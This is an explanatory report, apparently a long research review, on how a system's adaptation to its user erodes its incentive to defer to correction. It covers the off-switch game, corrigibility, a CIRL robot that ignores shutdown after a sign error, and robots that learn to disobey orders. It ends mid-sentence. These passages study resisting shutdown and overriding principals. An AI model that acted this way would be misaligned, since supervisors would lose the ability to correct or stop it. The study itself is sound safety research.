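# How adapting a learning system to its user affects its willingness and ability to be corrected

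## What it means to adapt a system and to keep it correctable

A learning system adapts when it changes its beliefs, internal settings or stored memory to fit one user, task or place. It stays correctable as long as the people responsible for it can stop, change, retrain or replace it. Users mostly want adaptation and will pay for it. Some AI safety researchers suspect that the better a system fits its user, the less it may defer to anyone, or the less effect retraining may have on it.

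*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) compares a machine that makes coffee good enough for everybody with one that learns what its owner likes and makes the best coffee for her. The researchers study robots that can hand a decision over to a human supervisor. They suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that a robot that is willing to do this at first might learn not to. They also point out that a designer can easily avoid this problem by not letting the robot change its parameters. But then the coffee machine couldn't learn its owner's taste.

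### What freezing a system gives up

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much it matters that help fits the user. In its experiment, a language model offered participants unprompted help with tasks. They got 41 percent right before the system had adapted to them, 62 percent with help that followed a model of the individual user, 55 percent with randomly adapted help, and 51 percent with help misaligned with the user. Participants therefore scored about seven points higher with fitted help than with random help, though scores varied a good deal (the standard deviations were 15 and 20 points). The rise from 41 percent is harder to interpret because participants had also had some practice by then. Still, they did worse with misaligned help than with random help, which suggests that the fit itself made some difference.

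Letting the system learn only what passes a check also has drawbacks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studies software agents that record lessons from experience and reuse them. Safeguards that limited which lessons an agent could keep reduced harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. Refusing updates is not always cautious, because when the rules of the task change, an agent that rejects the new lesson keeps following a rule that no longer holds.

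The part that changes differs from system to system. In a neural network it can be the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the network's output. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, also lists memory entries, tool definitions, libraries of skills and workflow rules. Many agents adapt through stored text and leave their weights unchanged because, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains, retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and training it on a handful of recent conversations tends to damage its general abilities. The difference matters considerably to a supervisor, who can read and delete a stored note but can't do the same with a weight.

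Adapting to a user is different from having few skills, although English uses "specialised" for both. The OECD defines AI systems as varying in their "adaptiveness after deployment", and gives as examples recommender systems that adjust to one person's preferences and voice recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. A vending machine with a single button has a very narrow range and never adapts, while a general chat assistant with a memory has a very wide range and may adapt a great deal. The argument that narrow systems are safer because they can do less does not depend on whether they learn from their users.

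### User, supervisor, designer

A system's user is the person or organisation it works for and adapts to, and its supervisor is whoever has the authority to stop, adjust, retrain or replace it. A woman with a coffee machine at home is both, because she drinks the coffee and decides whether to keep the machine. The designer built the machine before knowing who would buy it. Many other systems divide these roles differently.

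In September 2025 OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT, its chat assistant, after complaints from families who blamed it for contributing to deaths, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). When a teenager uses ChatGPT under these controls, the teenager is the user, a parent is a partial supervisor, and OpenAI is the designer. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that a parent who has linked the two accounts can stop ChatGPT from using saved memories to personalise its answers, and that the teenager cannot reverse this while the accounts are linked. But the teenager can end the link at any time, in which case the parent is notified and loses the controls. The parent's authority therefore depends on the teenager's consent, which is an odd arrangement but probably a common one in consumer software.

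The division is more complicated when a company builds on somebody else's model. Suppose a travel agency puts an assistant on its website using Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training the model, names three parties whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the end users. Here the agency is the operator and the traveller typing a question is the user. The agency can rewrite the assistant's instructions or switch to another provider, and Anthropic can retrain the model, so the two organisations share the supervisor's powers. Anthropic says that supporting human oversight "doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say", and that it doesn't mean blind obedience either, even to Anthropic.

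When a system's user and supervisor are different people, the system can suit its user better and better while moving away from what its supervisor wants. *More Than 1v1* (2026) describes this risk for AI tools that advise parents on a young child's development. Parents wanted advice that took account of the child's temperament, mood and tiredness and of the family's routines. But advice that leans too far towards a family's preferences may gradually depart from professional standards, so the paper suggests letting the tool personalise only within limits set by experts. Here the parents are the users and the clinicians set the standard. In the ChatGPT example a parent was the supervisor, so who fills each role depends on the arrangement.

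### Belief, updating and expected value

The claim that learning can make a system defer less rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a coffee machine has two recipes, strong and mild, and no information about which one its new owner prefers. A belief here is a probability that the system assigns to a possibility, so the machine's belief that she prefers strong starts at 0.5. Suppose also that an owner who prefers strong coffee presses the "strong" key on 80 percent of mornings, because she sometimes wants a change or presses the wrong key, and that an owner who prefers mild presses it on 20 percent.

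She presses "strong". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, weights each possibility by how likely it made her choice. Strong gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and mild gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the belief in strong rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. If she presses "strong" again the next day, and slips on different mornings are independent, it rises to 16/17, or about 0.94.

Now let the machine choose between serving strong coffee unasked and checking with her first. The right cup is worth 10 points and the wrong cup nothing. Checking always produces the right cup but costs a point in annoyance, so it is worth 9. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

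| Evidence so far | Belief in "strong" | Serve strong unasked | Check first | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.0 | 9 | 4.0 |
| One press | 0.80 | 8.0 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Two presses | 0.94 | 9.4 | 9 | −0.4 |

The last column shows the machine's incentive to defer, which is its expected gain from letting the supervisor decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is the best-known formal treatment of this reasoning. It describes a robot that has reason to let a person switch it off because it accounts for the possibility that its estimate of what is useful is wrong. In the coffee example, two mornings of learning removed the machine's incentive to ask, although nobody had reprogrammed it or changed its goal.

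For coffee this is the right outcome, since one wrong cup in seventeen is less of a nuisance than a question every morning. It looks worse when the machine's belief is mistaken, because the machine calculates the incentive from that belief alone. For example, her doctor may have told her to give up caffeine, but the machine's list has only "strong" and "mild", and she can't add "none" by pressing keys.

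### Corrigibility

The technical word for a system that accepts correction is "corrigible". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI research and defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though goal-directed systems have incentives by default to resist. Because the definition depends on what the creators regard as corrective, a corrigible system cooperates even when they are wrong about what needs correcting.

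By default, an agent has an incentive to resist correction, even without malice or a fear of death. Suppose an agent chooses its actions by their expected value under a scoring rule, or utility function, U. Its programmers realise that they should have given it a different rule, U*, and set about changing it. The agent judges this plan by U, and a future spent pursuing U* will usually score badly by U. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands that the programmers meant U* all along.

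Soares and his co-authors ask four things of a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

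Later work often addresses fewer of these demands. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for instance, deals with problems close to the first and leaves the other three aside. That is reasonable if the question is how to get a machine to switch off, but for systems that adapt, the demand that correction should survive change deserves the most attention. The ban on manipulation probably also becomes harder to satisfy, since a system that has studied a person closely is better able to steer her. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) include that concern in their description of a corrigible agent, which follows a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them".

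A system that keeps learning what people want is not necessarily corrigible. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately crude example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left to discover what satisfies them. The agent will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will also resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It learns only how to pursue the goal it was given, while its programmers need to change that goal because they got it wrong.

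Google DeepMind's safety researchers use a wider definition. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a corrigible system as one that cooperates with corrections from its developers or users and, more generally, helps to keep them informed and in control. They consider this plainly desirable at present, but think it possible that it will later conflict with letting agents work on their own, because a corrigible system may have to check in more often than people would like. Adaptation is attractive because a system that already knows its user's preferences can skip most of these questions, but skipping them also gives people fewer chances to correct it.

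### What a supervisor can lose

When a system adapts, its supervisor may lose any of four things. One is the system's willingness to defer, which the coffee machine lost after two key presses. This willingness can disappear while everything else works as before. In the coffee machine's case, a programmer could still open it up and reset its belief to 0.5 in a moment.

A system that accepts correction may still be hard to retrain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that in everyday speech, a corrigible person is one who is capable of being corrected or reformed. That takes more than cooperation. A pupil may accept every correction politely and make the same mistakes next week. Similarly, a neural network may put up no resistance to further training, yet the training may hardly change what it does. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a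 Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "teachability" for a harder version of the problem, which is whether a learner stays correctable when it can alter how it will learn in the future, for example by changing its own update rule. Research on networks that learn continuously usually treats the learning mechanism as fixed or leaves it under outside control.

Adaptation can also weaken safeguards that the designer has already trained in, such as a language model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and similar systems, describes two ways this happens in agents that modify themselves: training on their own output lowers the rate at which they refuse unsafe requests, and stored experience can contain unsafe patterns that override the original constraints. Sometimes a series of convenient choices may be enough. *SPEAR* (2026) gives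 the hypothetical example of an office worker who tells an AI agent to use her personal card just once because her company payment account is down. The agent proposes the card again the next time, she accepts because it is easy, and soon she is routinely lending her employer money without anyone having decided that she should. *SPEAR* recommends keeping such permissions and preferences where people can see and edit them, which would help her only if she checked them.

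Last, correctability depends on whether replacing the system is practical. A supervisor may have full formal power to switch a system off but stand to lose too much by using it. On a small scale, if a parent turns off the Health feature in ChatGPT's parental controls, OpenAI deletes the health data that the teenager had synced, and turning the feature back on does not automatically restore it. That loss is an inconvenience, but a firm whose assistant has spent several years learning its clients, habits and exceptions would lose far more by switching, and its managers might tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour before doing so. Even the coffee drinker would lose a little, since a new machine would start again at 0.5 and go back to asking.

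## One robot, one customer and an off switch

The coffee machine stopped asking its owner what she wanted because each question carried a one-point penalty for annoying her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell removed that penalty and worked out when a robot would still gain by letting a person overrule it. Their model has one robot, one decision and one person, here called the customer, who can press the robot's off switch. Like the coffee drinker, she is both user and supervisor.

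The robot is considering an action for the customer, such as booking her a hotel room, that is worth U to her, where U may be negative. She can tell a good action from a bad one when she sees it, but she can't write down a formula for what she likes, so the robot has only a belief about U. Its sole goal is to produce value for her. The robot moves first. It can act at once without giving her a say (for example, by disabling the switch), tell her its plan and wait for her answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

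| Robot's move | Value if she would press the switch | Value if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Ask and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In this game, the robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the customer allows an action worth U, and E[…] is an average over the robot's belief. She gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she presses the switch, so E[π(U) × U] is the expected value of asking. The rest of the formula is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. The robot gains by asking when Δ is positive.

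### A customer who never errs

Suppose the customer is perfectly rational, so she allows every action that is good for her and stops every action that is bad. If U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead and gets U, as she would have if it had acted without asking. If U is negative, she presses the switch and gets 0 instead of a loss. For every value of U, then, asking is at least as good for her as acting at once or switching off. The same is true on average, so Δ can't be negative. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, Δ is strictly positive, because acting at once would be a mistake if the action is bad, and switching off would be a mistake if it is good.

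This reasoning works even for a very confident robot, though the gain can become tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from a book by Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but asking now gains only 0.5, compared with 8 before.

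The robot must also treat the customer's answer as evidence about U. If it thinks the off switch is pressed at random, the expected value of asking is just an average of 0 and the action's expected value, so asking can never beat the better of acting and switching off.

### A customer who sometimes errs

The table below, calculated for this report from the formula for Δ, assumes that the robot's belief about U is normal (bell-shaped) with a mean of 1. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the belief is, decreases down the table, so a robot that has learned more about its customer will usually be further down. People sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge a plan, so the right-hand column is for a customer who makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, however much is at stake.

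| Standard deviation | Δ, customer never errs | Δ, customer errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 |

With the customer who errs, a robot whose only goal is her welfare does better by not letting her decide once the standard deviation falls below about 0.88. The customer is the same in the top and bottom rows, and she is right 95 percent of the time in both.

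A penalty for asking has much the same effect. If the penalty is 0.05 per question, asking is no longer worthwhile once the standard deviation falls below about 0.85, even if the customer never errs.

In Neth's hotel example, the robot Rob can itself cause the error by mishearing Alice's yes as a no, or the reverse. With the figures above, the less certain Rob should keep asking unless it mishears her more than about 31 percent of the time. For the more confident Rob, the limit is about 1.2 percent, which a speech recogniser in a noisy room could easily exceed.

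If the robot is completely certain, U is a known number and the expectations in the formula drop out. For a good action, Δ is π(U) × U − U, so the robot loses U every time the customer presses the switch. For a bad action, the robot would have switched itself off, so Δ is π(U) × U, a loss every time she lets the action through. Δ is therefore zero with a customer who never errs and negative with any other. (The paper's printed formula for this case appears to have its two branches swapped, but its conclusion is the same.) If the robot knows an action is worth 1 and asks the customer who errs 5 percent of the time, Δ is −0.05. Even a Δ of zero gives the robot little incentive to ask, since any drawback of asking would outweigh it.

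A robot is sometimes right to refuse to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has very little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors add that this argument is about the child's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

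### Variance, responsiveness and correction

People usually make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and a fixed 5 percent error rate doesn't reflect this. The paper therefore models a noisily rational customer, who allows an action worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 percent of the time. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows very large, her probability of allowing any action approaches 50 percent.

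For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the paper's Theorem 2 splits the incentive into a gain and a cost:

Δ = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the customer's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. If her answer doesn't depend on U, responsiveness is zero, and so is the gain from asking. A correction is any decision she makes that overrules what the robot would have done alone, which means pressing the switch when μ is positive. The expected loss is what the robot would lose on average if those corrections arrived at random.

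When the customer errs 5 percent of the time and the robot's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the gain is 0.218 and the probability of correction is 0.193. The difference is the 0.025 in the table. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the gain falls to 0.024, but the probability of correction falls only to 0.070. The robot then expects about seven in ten of her corrections to be slips, compared with about two in ten at a standard deviation of 1. Her error rate is the same in both cases, so the robot values correction less because it is more confident in the plan.

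### Why learning usually lowers the incentive

As a robot adapts, it usually proposes better actions and becomes more certain about them, and both changes reduce Δ. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, raising the mean from 1 to 2 cuts Δ from 0.083 to about 0.008 for the customer who never errs. For the customer who errs 5 percent of the time, Δ falls from 0.025 to about −0.09, because each mistaken veto now blocks a more valuable action.

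The formula for Δ also gives a more general result, which doesn't assume a bell curve or any particular pattern of mistakes. Suppose the robot is about to learn more about U from a source other than the customer's answer. Averaged over everything it might learn, the value of asking stays the same, because the new information doesn't change the customer's decision. The value of deciding alone rises or stays the same on average, because a better-informed robot chooses at least as well between acting and switching off. The robot should therefore expect further learning to lower its incentive to defer or leave it unchanged.

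An individual lesson can still increase the robot's incentive to consult the customer if it shows the robot that it may be wrong. If bad news moves the mean from 1 to 0 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the incentive to consult a customer who never errs rises from 0.083 to about 0.40.

*The Off-Switch Game* mentions a related danger among its limitations. A robot that could learn about U from sources other than the customer's decision might disable the switch first, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. In the model, the customer's decision is the robot's only source, but a product that adapts to its user has many others.

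Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, also did without the bell curve and the formula for noisy rationality. They found that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the customer's probability of deciding correctly in each of those cases. Their proof shows that acting at once beats asking when the good the customer would lose by wrongly stopping the robot exceeds the harm she would prevent by rightly stopping it (the printed theorem has an error in one symbol).

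In the worked example, with a standard deviation of 1, the customer's wrongful vetoes do 0.054 of harm and her rightful ones prevent 0.079, so the robot should ask. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the wrongful vetoes still do 0.050 of harm, but the rightful ones prevent only 0.004. Learning has removed most of the harm she could have prevented, but her mistakes still do almost as much harm as before.

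Wängberg and colleagues describe a customer who errs as a rational person who wants the opposite, so that the game fits standard theory, in which all players are rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and object that the robot in the model never learns anyone's preferences. The device is odd as psychology, but the arithmetic still holds, because someone with only two options who makes a mistake has chosen the opposite of what she should have.

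### What the designer can set

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might try to make it more uncertain than it needs to be. *The Off-Switch Game* tests this with a designer who knows from market research only how U varies across customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of her own U, and the designer chooses how noisy the robot assumes that signal is.

To extend the earlier example, suppose U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 across the market, and the errors in a customer's signals have a standard deviation of 1. The customer errs 5 percent of the time when asked. Before any signal, the robot's incentive to defer to her is 0.31. If she gives a signal of 1, U's mean stays at 1, its standard deviation falls to 0.89 and the incentive falls to 0.003. A second signal of 1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.67 and the incentive to −0.03, so the robot stops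 asking her.

The designer could prevent this by telling the robot that the signals are twice as noisy as they are. After the same two signals, the robot would have a standard deviation of 1.15 and an apparent incentive of 0.06, so it would keep asking. But the true gain from asking is still −0.03, so each question leaves the customer slightly worse off on average.

The paper's simulations show the same pattern. The robot produced the most value when its belief had the correct spread, the one Bayes' rule gives for the market data and the signal together. Widening the belief beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less valuable to its customers.

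The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. If only one action is possible, a robot that is unsure what the customer wants can propose it and let her judge. When there are many, it has to choose which one to propose, and the less certain it is about her preferences, the harder it is to tell which action is better. She can veto a poor proposal, but the veto doesn't tell the robot which of the others she would have preferred. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors suggest that giving robots an incentive to accept oversight will probably get harder as their decisions become more complex.

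The paper's Remark 2 says that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot will remain willing to defer. After enough good evidence, an accurate belief has little uncertainty left, so a robot that follows the advice perfectly will eventually stop deferring to a customer who makes mistakes. This is a success by the model's standard, but whether other people should see it as one depends on how much they trust the robot's belief.

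### Beliefs that are wrong, or that leave out doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can distort a robot's beliefs about what a person wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. The robot in the example can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. Depending on the person's tastes, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her, with equal probability. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

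A robot with this bug is still uncertain about the person's tastes, but it prefers the risky action either way. Nothing she tells it can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. She loses 50 points in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2 points to her, she would be better off without the robot, whatever instructions she gives.

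If the designer instead hard-wires the robot to obey the shutdown order whatever it believes, her expected gain is 0.9, provided the robot can't find a way around the switch. Carey argues that uncertainty alone would make a robot correctable only if it were uncertain about everything that might matter, and nobody knows how to build such a robot. This objection is strong because people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the machine, and the theorem about rational customers assumes that nothing has gone wrong with it.

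A robot may also stop deferring because of how it learns. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot learns how much butter a cook likes in her risotto from comparisons between pairs of recipes. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, stay with the old one or ask her. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned a preference from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never asked. When it also tracked how uncertain the estimate was, it sometimes asked, and even rough methods of tracking the uncertainty led to similar decisions. Thirty comparisons leave some uncertainty about a person's tastes, so the robot that never asked lacked an incentive to do so because it hadn't recorded that uncertainty.

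Collecting preferences carelessly can make the customer look unreliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to choose between two options they can't really compare. A customer in this position may choose one option today and the other next week. The robot will treat the inconsistency as error, although she made no mistake, and by the arithmetic above it will have less reason to defer to her. According to the paper, companies that train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers usually require them to pick one. The remedy would be to let people say they can't compare the two.

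Neth raises a more basic doubt about whether an AI agent would value the customer's answer at all. The result about rational customers resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under some other decision theories, an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and may turn down free information in case it is misleading. Exact updating is also too demanding for any realistic computer, and an agent that accounts for the chance of updating badly may sometimes rationally refuse information. These arguments are philosophical and don't rest on measurements of actual systems, but a designer might well want a robot that gives extra weight to worst cases, and that caution could weaken its incentive to ask.

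### When the robot and the customer know different things

So far the customer has known everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, an assistant wants to run some code that will delete files for a user. She knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it can see whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

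| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse with version 1.0, because a crash would hurt her more than a success would help, and agree with version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best arrangement therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational, they want the same thing and asking carries no penalty.

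An assistant can always defer without loss to a user who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Adaptation pushes towards the second case, because a system that learns its user's tastes and circumstances has less reason to consult her about them. It may not reach that case, since she may still know something about the world that the system has missed.

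Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant should ask about both types of code. When she sees the full number, it should run one type without asking and ask only about the other, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3. Her better knowledge makes her answer more useful for the code that might crash her computer, so the pair can do better overall by accepting small losses on the other type. Letting the assistant send her messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, adding a single possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. But if it can tell her everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss.

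In these games, the user's payoff is higher when the assistant asks less. But Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may capture only part of what a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it while avoiding the off switch could still be bad for the user. They leave open how often this happens outside constructed examples. Their game also ends after one decision, so it can't show how a robot's obedience changes as it learns from a long series of orders.

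## A robot that learns from repeated orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the robot already has a belief about its user when the game starts. A kitchen robot would have to build that belief from the orders its user gives day after day. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models such a robot and examines how often it would follow orders.

In each round of the game, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot takes whichever action it judges best for her, even if she ordered a different one. Each action has features, such as the strength, temperature and amount of milk of a cup of coffee, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights represent her tastes. Only she knows them, so the robot infers them from her orders, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Like the customer in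 the off-switch game, she is noisily rational. Her tastes never change, and nothing that happens in one round affects the next.

Obedience, in this model, is the probability that the robot carries out her order. The autonomy advantage is what she can expect to gain because the robot uses its own judgement:

A = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the action she ordered]

The paper writes the autonomy advantage as Δ, the symbol used above for the incentive to defer. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can only improve on the customer's orders by sometimes disobeying them. In the off-switch game the robot had to decide whether to consult the customer, but here it always hears from her, without penalty, and has to decide what to do with her answer.

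### Why a good learner disobeys

The paper's Theorem 1 describes the best possible robot, which averages its beliefs about the user's tastes and takes the action that scores highest under that average. Its autonomy advantage is not negative in any round, because the ordered action is always one of its options and, if its beliefs are correct, it picks a different action only when she can expect to gain by it.

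By Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate of a person's tastes eventually settles on the true ones, the share of her orders it obeys approaches the share that are optimal. Its autonomy advantage approaches the full amount she would lose through her mistakes if it always obeyed, so a person who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from a robot that overrules her. If a coffee drinker's orders are right 90 percent of the time, and the right cup is worth 10 points and the wrong one none, the robot ends up obeying 90 percent of her orders and earning her an average of one extra point per cup.

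According to Theorem 3, the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person never errs, a condition no real customer meets. If she never errs, today's order is the best choice under any tastes that fit her orders so far, so the robot has no reason to depart from it. Conversely, the best robot would eventually learn her tastes and depart from any order it could improve on, so if it never departs, her orders must have been optimal.

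Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and an error parameter β of 2, drawing tastes and features at random from a bell curve. As the robot learned, its obedience fell until it followed only optimal orders, while its autonomy advantage rose to the maximum. By this report's rough estimate, a person with these settings orders the best of the ten actions only about half the time, so a robot that had finished learning would disobey about half of all orders. Each time it disobeyed in the simulation, a better action than the one ordered existed. When people made more errors, the final advantage was higher, but the robot took longer to reach it because their orders were poorer evidence of their tastes.

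### The first order

Designers may want a new robot to obey at first, whatever it does later. The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, so it chose the tastes that would make its user's orders most probable and ignored any expectations it had before meeting her. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot obeys a first order if any other robot that acts on an estimate of her tastes would obey it. The proof requires only a technical limit on the size of the weights.

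A robot that starts with expectations about what people want may disobey even a first order. Suppose the coffee machine is programmed with market research showing that 95 percent of customers prefer strong coffee, and with the assumption that orders match what the customer prefers 90 percent of the time. A new owner's first order is for weak coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers strong coffee is still 68 percent, so the machine serves her strong coffee. She would probably return the machine, even though strong coffee is the better choice if the market research is accurate.

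Another practical advantage of the maximum-likelihood robot is that it takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone its user is. A wrong β scales all the estimated weights equally, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong β can change what the theoretically best robot does, because β determines how quickly the user's orders outweigh its prior expectations. If the machine above had assumed that orders were right 99 percent of the time, it would have served the weak coffee.

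### When her taste changes

The theorems assume that the user's tastes stay fixed. An example calculated for this report shows how much depends on that assumption. A coffee machine makes strong or weak coffee and starts with even odds on which its user prefers. Her orders match her preference 90 percent of the time, and the machine is programmed with that figure. Each order for strong multiplies the odds that she prefers strong by 9. After 20 such orders, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 quintillion to 1.

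Then her taste really changes, and she starts to order weak coffee. Each of these orders divides the odds by 9, so it takes 20 to bring the odds back to even. The machine treats those 20 orders as slips and serves strong coffee, then complies at the 21st. Its autonomy advantage was about 1 point per cup while her taste was stable. After the change it is −9, because an obedient machine would have earned her 9 points per cup and this one earns her nothing. Milli and colleagues warn that the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

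If she still orders strong by mistake one time in ten after the change, the machine will need about 26 orders on average to switch to weak. A machine that had learned from a year of daily orders would need about another year to switch. The machine's estimate of her reliability doesn't affect the figure of 21. Whether it assumed her orders were right 60 or 99 percent of the time, it would still need one weak order to cancel each strong one, plus one more to favor weak.

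The remedy is for the machine to allow for changes in her taste. Suppose it assumes a 5 percent chance that her taste has switched between one order and the next. After 20 orders for strong coffee, it assigns a 99.3 percent probability to her preferring strong. That drops to 94.4 percent before the next order, because she may have changed her mind in the meantime. One order for weak lowers the probability to 65 percent, so the machine still serves strong. A second order for weak lowers it to 16 percent, and the machine serves weak.

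| Assumed chance of change between orders | Orders for weak before the machine complies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 |

When the assumed chance of a change in her taste is 10 percent, the machine obeys every order, because an unexpected order is more likely to come from a new taste than from a slip. It then has no autonomy advantage. At 5 percent, it still catches most slips. If her taste never changed, it would serve the wrong cup about 2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a machine that always obeyed. The machine can therefore stay responsive to a change of taste and keep most of the benefit of adapting to her. Allowing for even a one-in-a-thousand chance of change provides most of that responsiveness.

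Real preferences do change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that almost any method of learning a person's preferences would give different answers at two sufficiently distant times. People may also still be learning what they like, as when someone tries a new kind of music. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found evidence that a system does worse if it treats such a person's behaviour as settled. In most cases, treating her as a learner was enough for good results, even when the system had the details of her learning wrong. Similarly, in the table, a poor guess about the rate of change does far less damage than ruling change out.

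*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a more elaborate version of the remedy, in which the robot is given several sets of preferences and learns how a person moves between them. Such methods have limits, though. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for some ways of inferring what a learning person wants, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

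### Missing features and extra features

A robot may also have the wrong list of things the person could care about. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving the robot fewer or more features than the person's tastes depended on. With features missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

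Suppose a robot judges coffee by strength alone and assumes that stronger is either always better or always worse. Medium coffee can then never be its first choice. A woman who likes medium won't get it, however often she asks, because the robot can't represent any tastes that would explain her order. A robot that considers more features has more ways to explain an order, which is probably why it obeys more. The paper's practical advice is to err on the side of too many features.

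The paper also has a test for missing features, which relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot should obey nearly every first order:

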